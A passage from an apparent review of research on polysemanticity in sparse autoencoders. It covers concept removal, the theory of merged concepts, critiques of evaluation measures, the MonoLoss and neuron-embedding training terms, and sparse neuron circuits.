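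Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove single concepts by reducing each latent's activation in proportion to how likely that activation was to come from the target concept. In a 65,000-latent autoencoder, this cut the model's accuracy by 62 percentage points on a target news topic and by only 2 on the other topics. When the target was a part of speech, accuracy fell by 58 points on the target and by 28 on the others. Setting the most relevant latents to zero was even less selective, lowering accuracy by 68 points on both the target part of speech and the others. The latents separate news topics fairly well, but many that carry information about nouns evidently also carry information about other parts of speech.

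Even a latent with well-separated responses can respond to a second topic. One latent responds differently to each news topic. For a sentence about Microsoft and Dell winning a military software contract, its activation was typical of business news but shifted towards the range for science and technology. Fereidouni and colleagues take this as a sign of polysemanticity, but the latent could also be responding to something the two topics share, such as companies that sell technology.

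### Why an optimal autoencoder can merge concepts

Mencattini and colleagues proved that making latents purer can reduce accuracy or sparsity, so better training might not remove the remaining polysemanticity. They also worked out when merging concepts is beneficial.

Suppose there are three concepts at right angles, A, B and C, but only two latents, both of which may be active at once. If each latent stands for a single concept, the best choice is to leave out the rarest, say A. The error is then 1 whenever A occurs. Alternatively, one latent can stand for "A and B together" and the other for C. The error is then 1 whenever A or B occurs without the other. The second arrangement is better if

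$$P(A \text{ and } B) > P(B \text{ without } A)$$

This condition depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated, which was the explanation in earlier accounts. If A occurs on 60% of inputs and B independently on 70%, merging them reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.46, although their correlation is zero. If A occurs on 1% of inputs and B on 10%, and A never occurs without B, the two are positively correlated, but merging them raises the error from 0.01 to 0.09.

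Since A is the rarer concept, the condition also means that each concept mostly occurs with the other. A person might see such a pair as one concept, just as most people would accept a neuron for "bride and groom". The theory therefore doesn't explain a unit that responds to both citations and Korean text, which rarely appear together.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, and added a penalty on latents whose directions mix concepts. Reducing the mixing led to higher error or more active latents, as predicted. But 20 directions can't all be at right angles to each other in six dimensions, and an average input contained only about 0.6 concepts, so crowding may have contributed to the mixing as much as co-occurrence did.

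### A test of the measures themselves

Mencattini and colleagues also use the theory to judge nine common measures of autoencoder quality. They compared pairs of autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma. In each pair, one autoencoder was at least as sparse and accurate as the other, and better in one of these respects. They argue that a faithful measure should rate the better autoencoder as more polysemantic, because greater sparsity or accuracy leaves less room for pure latents. A measure that ignored polysemanticity would get about half the pairs wrong.

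Automated interpretability did worst, giving the opposite ordering in 89% of pairs of TopK autoencoders and 99% of pairs of ReLU autoencoders. Only two measures beat chance on TopK autoencoders, both narrowly. Mencattini and colleagues suggest that descriptions written by language models may be an unreliable guide to polysemanticity.

However, the theorem doesn't support this test. It concerns the lowest polysemanticity that any autoencoder can achieve within given limits on error and active latents. Looser limits allow more autoencoders, which can't raise the minimum, so the theorem would hold for any quantity in place of polysemanticity. It doesn't apply to a comparison of two particular autoencoders, either of which may be far from the best possible. A simpler explanation of the results is that some autoencoders are better designed or better trained, which makes them sparser, more accurate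 and easier to describe. Automated interpretability has serious weaknesses, but this test isn't evidence of another.

### The latents that matter most

An average over all latents can hide problems in the few that are most active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 autoencoders and ranked each one's latents by their share of the total activation on an average input. In a typical autoencoder with thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the total activation. Sparser autoencoders tended to concentrate more of their activation in a few latents.

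To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent. A judge then used the description to put three new examples in order, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's range. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents by share of activation, and 64.1% for the rest. The judge did worse on the top quarter in about 65% of the autoencoders.

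The gap is small, but it persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire equally often, allowed longer descriptions or changed the language models. In BatchTopK autoencoders, accuracy was 61.5% for the top quarter and 69.9% for the bottom quarter, but two other autoencoder designs showed no significant gap.

A wrong ordering doesn't prove that a latent has several meanings. The description "cats" may be correct but not enough to predict which of two cat photographs activates the latent more. A second test avoids this problem and involves no language model. In 210 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known concepts, Zhang and Wang checked whether each latent fired only on inputs that contained a single concept. The top quarter did worse on this test too.

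Latents in the top quarter also had about 1.6 times as many near-copies (latents with almost the same decoder direction) as an average latent. These copies often fire on different inputs. In an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Yet when Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the model's activations, both changed its predictions in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

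A description of what activates these two latents would suggest that they have different functions. Comparing their top examples would not reveal the duplication either, because two latents that split one direction between different inputs would share few top examples. Pach and colleagues found that only 20 of about 75 million pairs of latents shared more than half of their top images. They took this as a sign that the latents represent different concepts, but it does not rule out this kind of duplication.

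### Rewarding similar reasons for firing

If sparsity only encourages single meanings indirectly, one alternative is to add a term to the loss that rewards them. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, did this by comparing the reasons a unit fires. Foote takes the products of inputs and weights that a unit adds up to compute its activation, and calls the list of them a neuron embedding:

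$$e = h \odot w$$

Here $h$ is the unit's input and $w$ its incoming weights. If a unit fires for cats because of some coordinates and for cars because of others, the two embeddings point in different directions. The extra loss term is the cosine distance between the embedding for the current input and a running average of the unit's earlier embeddings.

Foote tried this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits, using an autoencoder with 512 latents:

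| | Standard loss | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active per image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Mean distance between a latent's embeddings | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Drop in the network's accuracy | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Latents that never fire | 23.8% | 3.7% |

By this measure, latents became more monosemantic while activity became almost four times as dense. Foote suggests that each latent came to represent a single but broader feature. For example, one latent responds to lines and curves across the middle of the image, which appear in several digits.

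The measure is almost the same as the quantity the new term minimises, so an improvement was to be expected. A latent can also get a perfect score while still having several meanings. If it has a nonzero weight for only one of the 64 neurons, all its embeddings point in the same direction and the distance between them is zero, but the latent is then a copy of that neuron, with all of the neuron's meanings. Some of the improvement could have come from latents becoming more like single neurons, which might also help explain why activity became denser. Foote describes the work as early-stage research on a toy model.

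### Rewarding similar images

A more developed attempt turns the image-similarity score itself into a training signal. The difficulty is cost, because the score compares every pair of images. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a shortcut. If $h_n$ is the vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1, and $\tilde a_n$ is the latent's rescaled activation, then

$$\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, h_n \cdot h_m = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Big\|\sum_n \tilde a_n h_n\Big\|^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2\right)$$

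Expanding the squared length counts every pair of images twice and also pairs each image with itself. The last term removes these self-pairs. The right-hand side takes only one pass through the images, which cut the calculation time for 50,000 images from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds. The extra loss is 1 minus the average score of the active latents in each batch, and it adds about 4% to the training time.

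Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder on three image encoders, with and without this term. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on CLIP, adding the term raised the average score from 0.361 to 0.514 and barely reduced the share of variance reconstructed, from 78.6% to 78.1%. For an encoder trained with class labels, the score rose from 0.137 to 0.424 and the variance reconstructed fell from 67.8% to 64.5%. The score fell in only one setting, and the drop was slight.

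Higher scores are unsurprising when the training loss rewards them directly. Class purity, another name for the class consistency rate, is a more independent check. It rose in all 12 combinations of encoder and autoencoder, from 14.4% to 46.2% in the CLIP example, from 15.2% to 72.3% in the best case, and from only 0.2% to 0.4% in the worst.

Some of this rise probably reflects rarer firing, since a latent that is 72% pure can fire on at most 69 images when each class has 50 test images. But the examples suggest that weak activations improved too. The images that activated one latent most strongly showed polar bears and ice with or without the extra term. The images that activated it weakly included sports and food without the term, but were mostly bears with it.

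The same loss can train units in an image classifier directly. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied it to the existing last layer during fine-tuning, the network overfitted to a fixed set of images, so they added a new linear layer before the classifier and applied the loss there. One unit in this layer fired on 73 images, compared with 2,837 for the unit at the same rank in a network without the loss.

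A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.3% to 80.9% at the strongest setting but fell very slightly at the three weaker ones. This shows that rewarding similar images need not harm a classifier. However, the evidence about meaning comes from selected units in an added layer, so it doesn't show that neurons elsewhere in the network became less polysemantic.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

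Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons can support circuits as sparse as those made of autoencoder latents, although one reason for fitting autoencoders to language models was the belief that neurons are too entangled to trace a computation through. They traced subject–verb agreement to a circuit of about 100 neurons in a model trained without a sparsity penalty, and they did so without a second network.

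This result suggests that ordinary training concentrates at least some computations in relatively few neurons, since such a small circuit would not be enough if each feature the task needs were spread thinly over thousands of them. It also makes the earlier comparisons look less favourable to autoencoders, because Pach and colleagues and Fereidouni and colleagues compared latents with coordinates that, unlike MLP neurons, have no preferred axes. Neurons also have a practical advantage, since an autoencoder leaves part of every activation unexplained.

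But the size of a circuit doesn't show what its neurons represent. A neuron that helps detect plural subjects could also respond to HTTP requests, and a test of short English sentences would never show it. Several neurons could also jointly represent one feature without making the circuit much larger. To find out whether each of the 100 neurons has a single meaning, researchers would have to examine its activations, including weak ones, on the full range of text the model can process.
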